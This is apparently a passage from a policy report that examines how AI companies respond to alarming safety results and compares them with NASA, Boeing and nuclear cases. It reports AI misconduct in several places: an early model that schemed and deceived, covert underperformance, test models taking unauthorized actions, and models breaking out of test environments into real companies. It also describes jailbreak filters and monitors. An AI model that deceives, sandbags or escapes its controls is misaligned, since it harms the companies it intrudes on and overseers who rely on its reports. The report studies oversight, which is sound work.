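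Secrecy and privacy explain little in this case, since xAI had no trade secret to protect by withholding the warnings and, as far as the reports show, did not withhold them from Musk. He heard the objections, but he had believed since long before the scandal that such restrictions amount to censorship, so the scandal can't have caused that belief. Commercial motives would also explain the loose rules, because xAI was competing for users with larger rivals. Threat rigidity might explain why xAI first responded in a familiar way, by limiting who could use the tool instead of fixing it. But charging for access may just have been the fastest change an engineer could make that week.

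The record does not show what happened between the staff's general warnings and the release of the feature. The safety team of two or three people may never have tested the image editor with the requests that users later made. If so, xAI lacked specific evidence of the problem because it had not paid anyone to look for it. If the team did test the editor, the results and the list of recipients would show whether Musk received a specific warning or only a general one. Whether xAI replaced Stark, Mu and Chen, and let their replacements delay a release, would also indicate how seriously it took the warnings afterward.

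## Anthropic's safeguards, revised commitments and public dissent

Anthropic has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it later did. But the documents are the company's own account and contain little about who disagreed with whom. Some disagreement became public in September 2026, when a researcher resigned and several colleagues endorsed much of his warning.

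### A danger that Anthropic could not rule out

Until 2026, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Before May 2025, it released all its models under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers were to assume that attackers had funding and up to a year, and to compare what those attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023.

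Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to make a convincing case that a new model was well below this threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted weaker safeguards, as it is on the builders of a SUBSAFE submarine.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold not to need stronger safeguards, but it did somewhat better than earlier models on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to have stronger safeguards ready for its next top model, whether or not tests showed a need for them. That model, Claude Opus 4, was clearly better at tasks involving acquiring viruses, and experts who probed it saw more worrying behavior.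 Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested.

None of this proved that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), it was still investigating. Anthropic called the step precautionary, but it had little choice, because its own rule required ASL-3 if it could not rule out the danger.

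### What the safeguards did

Anthropic designed the filters mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defenses. The experts it consulted thought a weapon-maker would need repeated help over a long period, so a trick that extracted one fact would matter much less. The filters were classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and blocked dangerous ones. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses and generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate monitors looked for jailbreaks the classifiers had missed, and Anthropic paid outsiders to find new ones.

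Filters are useless against someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs the model independently. Anthropic therefore introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are so large that a thief would have to move an unusual amount of data, which could reveal the theft.

Anthropic also exempted some vetted customers from the filters because legitimate research sometimes overlaps with dangerous uses. It seems to have used a similar arrangement for its later Mythos models. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* mentions that Anthropic restricted a less-protected version of Mythos 5.1 to a small number of American organizations. The article does not say whether a bad test result prompted the restriction.

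### A warning without a threshold

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even for use within Anthropic, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and said it had since fixed a fault in the version Apollo tested.

The policy's thresholds at the time covered only capabilities, so Anthropic had no rule for dealing with a deceptive model. Anthropic made information more widely available by publishing an evaluator's advice against release, although this was presumably easier once it could describe the fault as fixed.

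Anthropic had also made ASL-3 easier to meet eight days before the launch. The only insiders the security standard had explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. According to Anthropic's change log, the amended standard excluded all sophisticated insiders, which under the policy's definition meant any employee who could get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger depended on many people getting an unfiltered model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make that possible. That is plausible, but a thief who posted the weights online would disable every filter at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI companies, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy's requirements had "changed somewhat when inconvenient."

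The policy already gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so control did not become more centralized. Anthropic drew on and shared more information, consulting weapons experts and outside testers and then publishing much of its reasoning. It put resources into filters and security, and expected the new standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Staff also had to learn new routines, such as tracking how data left the company's systems. Anthropic's account gives no indication that the release was late.

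This is only weak evidence against threat rigidity, because there is no sign that managers felt threatened. They had expected such a result for months and already had a written response to it.

### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models' abilities. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, called this pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic wrote that even if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

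The table compares three versions of the policy. The emergency exception in the first version comes from an account by GovAI.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When would Anthropic stop? | Whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. | If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place. | If it was clearly ahead of all rivals with a highly capable model and could not make a strong case that the risk was contained, or if all such rivals had stronger protection. |
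| What if rivals were less careful? | It might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. | It might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. | It makes no general promise to delay. |

The conditions in version 3.0 will rarely be met. One requires clear evidence that no competitor is about to build a comparable model, and Anthropic could resume as soon as it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show the model is safe, so Anthropic is released from that promise if even one competitor cannot.

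Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved safeguards it had yet to build, including security strong enough to stop hackers working for a government, to the list of recommendations for the whole industry. As GovAI points out, Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. Reaching that threshold would have required the company to argue publicly that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

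### Why Anthropic dropped it

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to establish that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

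The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness, whereas Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to act. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible."

All three reasons led to the argument that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

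GovAI describes another justification. If a company must stop work once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff have a strong incentive to find that the model has not crossed it. Removing that requirement could therefore make the assessments more honest. Anthropic now has to say in its Risk Reports when it considers a model's risk significant, even if it goes ahead.

GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they thought a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting an unacceptable risk while justifying release would not get the same reaction.

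Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the rule later. His main complaint was that people had relied on the pledge. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and supported abandoning it, but he also thought Anthropic could still deserve to lose trust for having made the promise.

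Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged what the political environment would look like by 2026. He thought the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could verify more of them.

### Learning, or the familiar course

AI companies usually keep training and releasing stronger models. The pause pledge was the part of Anthropic's policy most likely to interrupt this, and Anthropic removed the pledge as its models approached the thresholds. The company openly described the change as restructuring the policy before the company reached the higher levels.

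Some of the revisions clearly reflected what Anthropic had learned. Its own tests had shown that a model's safety can remain uncertain for months, and it replaced fixed lists of safeguards with written arguments about risk that reviewers can dispute. It also began to report on some models it uses only internally. Nobody could have been sure in 2023 that these procedural changes would be necessary.

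The case for dropping the pledge is different, because it depends mostly on competition. Anthropic already knew about its competitors in 2023, when it wrote the footnote rejecting them as an excuse. If it had learned only that its tests were ambiguous, it could have kept the pledge and changed how it decided when to pause. It did also learn that governments were slower to act than it had hoped, which makes pausing alone less useful. Still, the ASL-3 safeguards had been affordable, by its own account, and it gave up the promise that might have cost it much more. Dropping the pledge therefore looks more like a return to the familiar course than a lesson from experience.

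Kaplan's argument about competitors is enough to explain the decision without supposing that stress had impaired anyone's thinking, so the decision need not be an example of threat rigidity. According to Slashdot's summary of TIME's report, Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR reviewed an early draft of the policy, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved it unanimously. A frightened company would be less likely to show a draft to an outside evaluator. Anthropic also changed its rule publicly and did not claim that the danger had shrunk, whereas NASA repeatedly waived the O-ring launch constraint while keeping it formally in force.

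Formal control over model releases became slightly more concentrated. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to tell its directors and trustees about a decision to release a model before acting on it. Since version 3.0, it normally tells them afterwards, although they must approve any report that relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models.

Employees with regular clearance had been entitled to summaries, and in version 3.0 of its policy Anthropic promised them the full Risk Reports. By July 2026, the policy no longer guaranteed every one of them an unredacted copy. Concern about leaks could easily explain that change. Anthropic also set public goals for new security and monitoring projects but did not commit to a budget or a number of staff.

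Mowshowitz predicted that the behavior of rivals would become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead, and promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for a long time at serious sacrifice. A partial test came within months, when models that Anthropic was testing took unauthorized actions in the real world. The company took steps to pause training while it investigated, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. So Anthropic could still stop some work without a pledge requiring it to. But Nolan doesn't report how long the pause lasted or what Anthropic gave up, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly developing more powerful models at the same time.

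### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

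Coxon therefore rejected the argument behind Anthropic's February revision. He complained that people who understood the danger carried on anyway. He did not accuse the company of hiding a test result or ignoring a particular report.

Coxon also accused executives and senior researchers of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to raise the company's value by making its technology sound powerful.

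Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to find one, as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

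The estimate is Hubinger's personal judgment about future systems. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month that he considered the risk from current models low. His estimate was close to earlier opinions in the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

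Samuel Marks, who led another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said the companies persist because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also pointed to models from several developers that had broken out of test environments and into real companies. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," according to Fortune (2026).

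### Does the dissent fit the theory?

So far, the open dissent fits the 1981 theory, which predicts it when members blame their own group for a threat or doubt that they can overcome it. Hubinger's statement meets the second condition almost word for word. Marks and Coxon both saw the danger in technology that their own company was building.

But these researchers also blamed competitors, and the belief that rivals would be worse may have kept Hubinger and Marks at Anthropic. The group appears to have split over how much weight to give the danger and the race. Coxon agreed with his colleagues about both, but he no longer thought the race justified taking part.

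The extent of Hubinger and Marks's dissent is also debatable. They confirmed that the risk was real and that nobody had solved it, and Marks criticized the pressures on the whole industry. In the statements that news outlets quoted, neither called on Anthropic to stop, and Hubinger defended its efforts. Disagreeing with the leadership about whether to continue would have tested its authority more directly than agreeing with it about the danger.

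Many people at Anthropic had believed for years that AI could be catastrophic, yet, as Nolan notes, the company had largely avoided public rebukes from its own staff. That belief alone can't explain why three employees spoke up in one week. The models' break-ins that summer may have made the danger more concrete. In July, more than 1,300 employees of several AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, which may have made it easier to speak. Coxon's post then gave colleagues something specific to confirm.

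Anthropic's rules may also have contributed to the frank statements. Before the 2026 revision, the company had already promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Departing OpenAI staff lacked such protection until 2024. This protection, along with a culture in which people discuss extinction openly, explains the statements more easily than a loss of cohesion under threat does.

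A fair test of the theory would need separate evidence of what employees believed before they spoke out. The July letter could help, because people signed it before Coxon resigned. The theory would gain support if Anthropic's signatories saw the main danger in their own company's work and later dissented more than colleagues who mainly feared rivals.

There is little sign that control loosened after the resignation, since the policy left the main safety decisions with the same two people. Information spread mostly outside the company, since Marks's account implies that senior people inside already knew how serious the concerns were. The training pause began before Coxon left, so it was not a response to his resignation. In October Anthropic changed its routine by giving METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees, but nothing shows that the dissent caused this. Anthropic was also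 preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation approaching $2 trillion, and would have to describe its risks to investors. Executives' messages from that September could show whether they treated their colleagues' statements as a threat to the sale or as a reason to reconsider the pace of the work.

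## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares how each organization responded to a warning, an accident or a scandal.

| Case | Did control centralize? | Did information narrow? | Did resources shift? | Did routines change? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | At Thiokol, yes. At NASA, no. | Yes, above Marshall | Somewhat, into seal tests | No | Strong: testimony and documents |
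| Columbia, 2003 | Only over the photographs | Yes | No | No | Strong: emails and logs from the flight |
| Boeing, 2018–2019 | Little sign of it | It widened slowly | Partly, into new software | No | Good on what Boeing told outsiders, poor on internal debate |
| Davis-Besse, 2001–2002 | Hardly | Yes | Not toward the leak | No | Strong: official inquiries |
| Nuclear utilities after 1979 | Partly, in a shared institute | Only toward the public | Yes | Yes | Fair: plant ratings are secret |
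| US Navy after 1963 | Yes, then it divided | No | Yes | Yes | Fair: largely the Navy's account |
| OpenAI's halts and canceled release, 2026 | No clear sign | It spread inside, more slowly outside | Yes | In training, yes. In releases, little. | Fair: company posts, some outside tests |
| OpenAI's dismissals, 2026 | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: conflicting accounts |
| Meta's research rules, 2021 | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Yes, toward vaguer reports | Fair: documents from critics |
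| Meta's chatbots, 2025–2026 | Unclear | Apparently not | Unknown | After press reports | Weak to fair: messages a litigant chose |
| xAI's image editor, 2025–2026 | Unclear | Apparently not | No sign of it | Slowly, under outside pressure | Weak: mostly unnamed sources |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Fair: company account, public rules |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge, 2026 | Slightly | Mixed | No stated budget | Yes, on paper | Good on the text, weak on motives |
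| Dissent at Anthropic, 2026 | No clear change | No | Unknown | No change clearly linked to it | Weak: public statements |

The four organizations that missed or dismissed a warning (rows 1–4) all kept their routines. This is almost true by definition, since an organization that changes how it works after a warning has not ignored it. The answers about control and information are therefore more useful for testing the theory.

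### Who took control, and how they used it

Control clearly moved to fewer people in three cases. At Thiokol before the Challenger launch, and at NASA during Columbia's flight, this cut short a safety response already under way. But after the Thresher sank, Navy headquarters took over submarine certification and reform began quickly.

Centralization seems to have sped up whatever the people in charge already favored, but decentralization didn't guarantee caution either. Boeing spread responsibility so widely that the MAX's chief project engineer approved the redesign of MCAS without knowing about a pilot's slow reaction in the simulator. A more centralized company might have connected the two sooner.

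At AI companies, the chief executive usually had the final say even before an alarming result arrived, so control could hardly move further up. This concentration of power has had opposite effects. OpenAI halted training within hours of disclosing its agents' activity on government websites, which would have been harder if several divisions had needed to agree. At xAI, Musk reportedly disliked the restrictions on the image generator, and nothing suggests that anyone there could overrule him. At some companies, outsiders can't tell who has the power to halt a deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could do so independently of the executives.

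### Where information stopped

The prediction about information fits more of the cases than the prediction about control. It also fit the 1985 business simulation experiment better. At NASA and Davis-Besse, decision-makers either did not receive facts that staff knew or received them without the accompanying doubts.

The AI cases mostly look different. According to the available accounts, warnings reached senior people at xAI, Meta and OpenAI, who had to judge how serious the warnings were. When these companies withheld information, they mostly withheld it from outsiders. Meta's research rules are the main exception, because they affected what its own researchers wrote down.

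Testers can also miss problems because they tend to find only what they look for. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do, manage or study red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. One interviewee worked at a large social media platform, where his team of four divided up a list of keywords to monitor and did not discuss anything beyond it. Another, who worked for a red-teaming contractor, said his team had produced fake news of a weather disaster. Managers at first thought it might attract users to the product, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders.

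That is one man's account, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience in the work. Few of them had jobs comparable to testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Someone who only counted the recipients of a test report would still miss this kind of narrowing, because the report would be a complete account of incomplete testing.

Staff may also keep quiet without being told to. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by a marketing firm, Movchan Agency, in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept a concern to themselves in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing equity. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, and the "AI workers" may not be people who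 build the largest models. A single survey also can't show whether silence increased under threat, as the theory predicts.

Other evidence points to lively argument inside the leading companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described debates at the two companies about whether to stop releasing the most powerful models to the public, and even whether to train new ones. So neither company can have suppressed dissent very thoroughly. But several employees of frontier companies thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The warnings may have been softened before they reached the executives, or the executives may have heard them and disagreed.

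### More money for safety, the same cycle of releases

Whether AI labs show Gilbert's pattern of new resources inside an old routine depends on how broadly one defines a routine. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their daily work a good deal. OpenAI began monitoring previously unmonitored training runs, and Anthropic built filters and started tracking how data left its systems.

Over the longer term, both companies still train a model, test it, repair what they can, release it and start on a stronger one. David Robinson was complaining about this cycle when he criticized OpenAI. In repeating it, OpenAI resembles the newspapers Gilbert described. But Gilbert could call the newspapers' routines rigid because the old format plainly didn't suit the new medium, while people still disagree about whether this cycle suits AI.

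How much extra spending on tests can achieve depends on when the tests happen. The red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed often worked on finished products just before release. A finding at that stage can delay the launch or lead to another filter, but it comes too late to change the design. A company that doubled its spending on such tests would fit Gilbert's pattern. OpenAI's decision to monitor models during training is a bigger change, because staff can intervene while the model's behavior is still forming.

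The two companies have also described changes that could affect the cycle. OpenAI told Mills in November 2026 that it had adopted safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, to allow for more security. Neither company said in these statements how long the delays were or might be.

Some insiders would prefer to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would interrupt releases but not training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that broke into other organizations' systems in the summer had not been released.

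xAI and Meta's chatbots fit Gilbert's pattern less well, because there is no good evidence that either company put much more money into safety after its scandal.

### What is different about AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, whereas Boeing kept delivering the MAX after the first crash. But AI companies have not always acted before something went wrong. OpenAI's halts in training followed real intrusions into other people's systems, and xAI restricted its image editor only after users had made sexualized pictures of real people.

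AI companies get their warnings earlier, but the warnings are easier to dispute. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is an anomaly. The model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Even Thiokol's engineers, who had burned rubber and blackened grease as evidence, could not prove their case in one evening.

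OpenAI and Anthropic publish some findings that make them look bad, such as OpenAI's study of covert underperformance and Apollo's advice against releasing Claude Opus 4. Boeing, by contrast, copied its "catastrophic" simulator result into internal documents for years without telling the regulator. Publication gives outsiders something to check and makes a finding harder to forget, but it doesn't oblige the company to act. For example, OpenAI kept selling the model that had underperformed.

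Regulators had more power over the older industries. The NRC could shut down a reactor and the FAA could ground an aircraft, while AI developers don't need any American agency's approval to release a new model. The government can still intervene quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. Such an order can stop a model, but it doesn't give the government inspectors who know how the company handles its test results.

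Finally, an AI company can change a product in days. xAI restricted its image editor twice in one week, whereas Boeing's planes stayed grounded for well over a year. This speed makes caution easier, since a company can withdraw a feature and restore it days later, but it also makes it more tempting to release first and repair later. However quickly a company changes its product, it can't recall weights that a thief has copied or undo an intrusion into another company's systems.

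### Racing, lawyers, secrets and habit

Commercial racing best explains Boeing's resistance to simulator training and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge. This explanation doesn't depend on fear, since calm managers can also decide that a delay isn't worth it. Some companies, including OpenAI, have rules that let them relax safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines this practice. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors.

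Racing does not easily explain why OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. It also makes hurried decisions weak evidence for threat rigidity. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists "permanent and relentless rush work" among the preconditions of disaster that are common in information technology. If people are always in a hurry, an alarming test did not cause the hurry that followed it. Staff complaints also predate the events of 2026. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported significant concerns among lab workers more than two years earlier.

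A company that fears lawsuits would probably write vague documents and tell outsiders little, while its own staff could still get the facts. That fits Boeing's first bulletin, OpenAI's slowness to tell the organizations whose systems its agents had entered and, perhaps, Meta's research rules. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter to AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. AIWI had been asking the company's staff whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, which they could answer without revealing a trade secret. Fear of lawsuits may explain that letter too, but it does not explain well why OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish damaging findings.

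A company concerned with information security should withhold its methods and release its conclusions. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra when it announced the model's hacking ability without explaining how to reproduce it. Security does not explain a delay in warning the victims of a break-in, because they need the information to protect themselves. Companies also have ordinary business reasons to keep a whole model secret. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers in 2025 whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. The main reasons the researchers gave for keeping such models internal were to preserve a lead over competitors (12 interviews), to save scarce computing power (10) and to stop the abilities from spreading (6). A company could have all of these reasons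 without being in distress.

Normalization of deviance is the strongest alternative to threat rigidity as an explanation of the older cases, and Barkett and colleagues argue that it is happening at AI companies too. They look for four conditions: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, a division of labor that keeps warnings away from decision-makers, and outside oversight that loses its independence. Boeing, for example, drew on past success when it argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well in a military tanker, as Kroll and colleagues recount, although the MAX's version differed in important ways.

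The best AI example comes from the summer of 2026, before anyone was alarmed. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their models' hacking ability without protections they used on public versions. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during such tests. Testers have a good reason to turn off a model's refusals, but not to leave the model unmonitored. Two rivals made much the same mistake when neither was in a crisis, which suggests that the cause was accepted practice in the field rather than frightened management.

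Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning and adapting. To test whether companies are learning or normalizing danger, they propose tracking revisions to safety policies over several years. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive if companies are normalizing danger.

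The cases so far give a mixed answer. OpenAI began to rewrite its rules after the Hugging Face break-in, which looks like learning if the new rules turn out to be stricter. Anthropic cited both ambiguous tests and competitors' behavior to justify its February revision. The proposed method can't separate normalization from racing, because a company that deliberately loosened its rules to keep up with competitors would produce the same pattern as one that loosened them gradually without noticing. A rival's release can also be new information about safety, if it changes how much harm one company could prevent by holding back.

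The remaining possibility is that managers were handling a crisis well. Competent managers in an emergency also put one person in charge, limit who sees dangerous details, spend more and follow procedures they have practiced. A well-run company can therefore show much of what threat rigidity predicts, most clearly centralization.

### An illustration: how little centralization proves

The numbers here are invented. Suppose 200 companies have each just received an alarming test result, and 100 respond rigidly while 100 respond prudently. Control centralizes at 80 of the rigid companies and 70 of the prudent ones.

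An observer who knows nothing else about a company should give it a 50 percent chance of being rigid. If the observer then learns that control centralized there, the company must be one of 150, of which 80 are rigid. The chance of rigidity is now 80/150, or about 53 percent. In the usual notation:

P(rigid | centralized) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.53

The observer has learned very little, because centralization is common in both groups. More clues of the same quality would each help only a little. Five independent clues, each 80 percent likely under rigidity and 70 percent likely under prudence, would raise the chance of rigidity to about 66 percent. Real clues are rarely independent, so the true figure would usually be lower.

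A rarer sign can be much stronger evidence, even if most rigid companies never show it. Suppose that 40 percent of rigid companies, but only 5 percent of prudent ones, would turn down a cheap and confidential test that might confirm the danger. Seeing a company turn one down would raise the chance that it is rigid from 50 to about 89 percent.

The calculation includes only two explanations, rigidity and prudence, but real cases have more. For example, the refusal to photograph Columbia is strong evidence against prudence, though it doesn't distinguish threat rigidity from normalization of deviance.

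### What outsiders cannot see

Companies choose much of what outsiders learn about them. Even an evaluator with unusual access depends on the companies' consent. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence, but the companies had a right of approval over that evidence.

Uneven disclosure distorts comparisons between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic take up five of the eight AI rows in the table, and many of their faults are visible because the companies described them. Google DeepMind has no row, but that isn't evidence that its managers handle bad results either well or badly.

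Graders face the same difficulty. Only five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and three of the four that didn't (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received failing grades overall. Those grades may reflect dangerous conduct, or they may partly reflect a lack of documents to grade. Both are fair grounds for criticism, but the grades don't show what happened inside a company after a particular result, which is the subject of the four questions. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's halts in training.

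Written policies are easier to score than behavior. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25 percent for its "speak-up culture" because the company's framework mentions a policy for raising concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. The score is based only on that document, so staff may speak more or less freely than it suggests. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* found that seven companies' published reporting channels differ widely in whom they protect and how independently complaints are reviewed.

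People who leave are unrepresentative of staff as a whole. Those who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and those who were fired may be angrier. Contented employees have little reason to contact journalists. AIWI has studied six whistleblowers who eventually gave their names and found sixteen more cases in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. These cases show that particular concerns existed, but not how many employees shared them. Current staff rarely speak under their own names, though Nolan reported that some Anthropic researchers did so when they endorsed a resigning colleague's warning.

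Researchers who recruit their own interviewees only partly avoid this problem. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, seven of whom worked at a frontier AI company at the time. People who agree to discuss runaway AI progress for an hour may well think about it more than those who decline.

None of these studies tracks a company from before an alarming result to after it, as a test of threat rigidity would require. Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual, and Ren and colleagues studied red teaming in general. AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including Google DeepMind and xAI. The questions cover what keeps people from speaking up and how their employers evaluate concerns. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies.

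## Countermeasures inside the company

Some measures help against stress, habit and competition alike, so a company can adopt them without first working out which is most likely to distort its decisions. Most of these measures have to be in place before an alarming result arrives, because afterwards the managers who would have to adopt them will be under pressure.

### Rules fixed in advance

Threat-rigidity theory predicts that people under pressure will do what they have learned best. A company can use this by making the safe response the one its employees know best.

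To do that, a rule has to specify a test, a score, an action, the person who carries it out and a deadline. "If the model invents results in more than 2 percent of assignments, the release manager suspends the release date the same day" leaves little to argue about, unlike "the company will respond appropriately." Once the score passes the limit, the action starts by default, and anyone who wants something else has to ask for an exception. The burden of proof then falls on the people who want to carry on, as it does under SUBSAFE.

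The evidence for such rules comes from cases rather than experiments. Anthropic followed such a rule with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so with Astra. But Anthropic had expected its result, so its case is little evidence of how well a rule works when the result is a surprise.

The 1981 theory also gives a reason to be careful about which actions a rule requires, since a well-learned response can do harm when the problem is new. A rule that required a particular repair, such as more training on honest examples, could commit the company to the wrong one. It is safer to require the company to halt, run a second test and share the result more widely, since these steps are useful whatever the fault turns out to be.

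Rules fail when managers can decide that a case doesn't count, as NASA's managers did with the O-ring launch constraint. Rules also fail when nobody foresaw the problem. OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, cover dangerous abilities but set no limit on deception.

The most serious weakness is that the company can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic loosened a security standard eight days before the company had to meet it, and later dropped its pledge to pause. A developer needs to be able to revise its rules, since it will make mistakes about a technology that changes every few months, but it could make weakening them slower and more awkward. It could apply a looser rule only to models whose training has not begun, and require the board to approve the change after reading which current models would fail the old version. The board could repeal these restrictions too, but employees would probably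 notice.

### Authority to stop work

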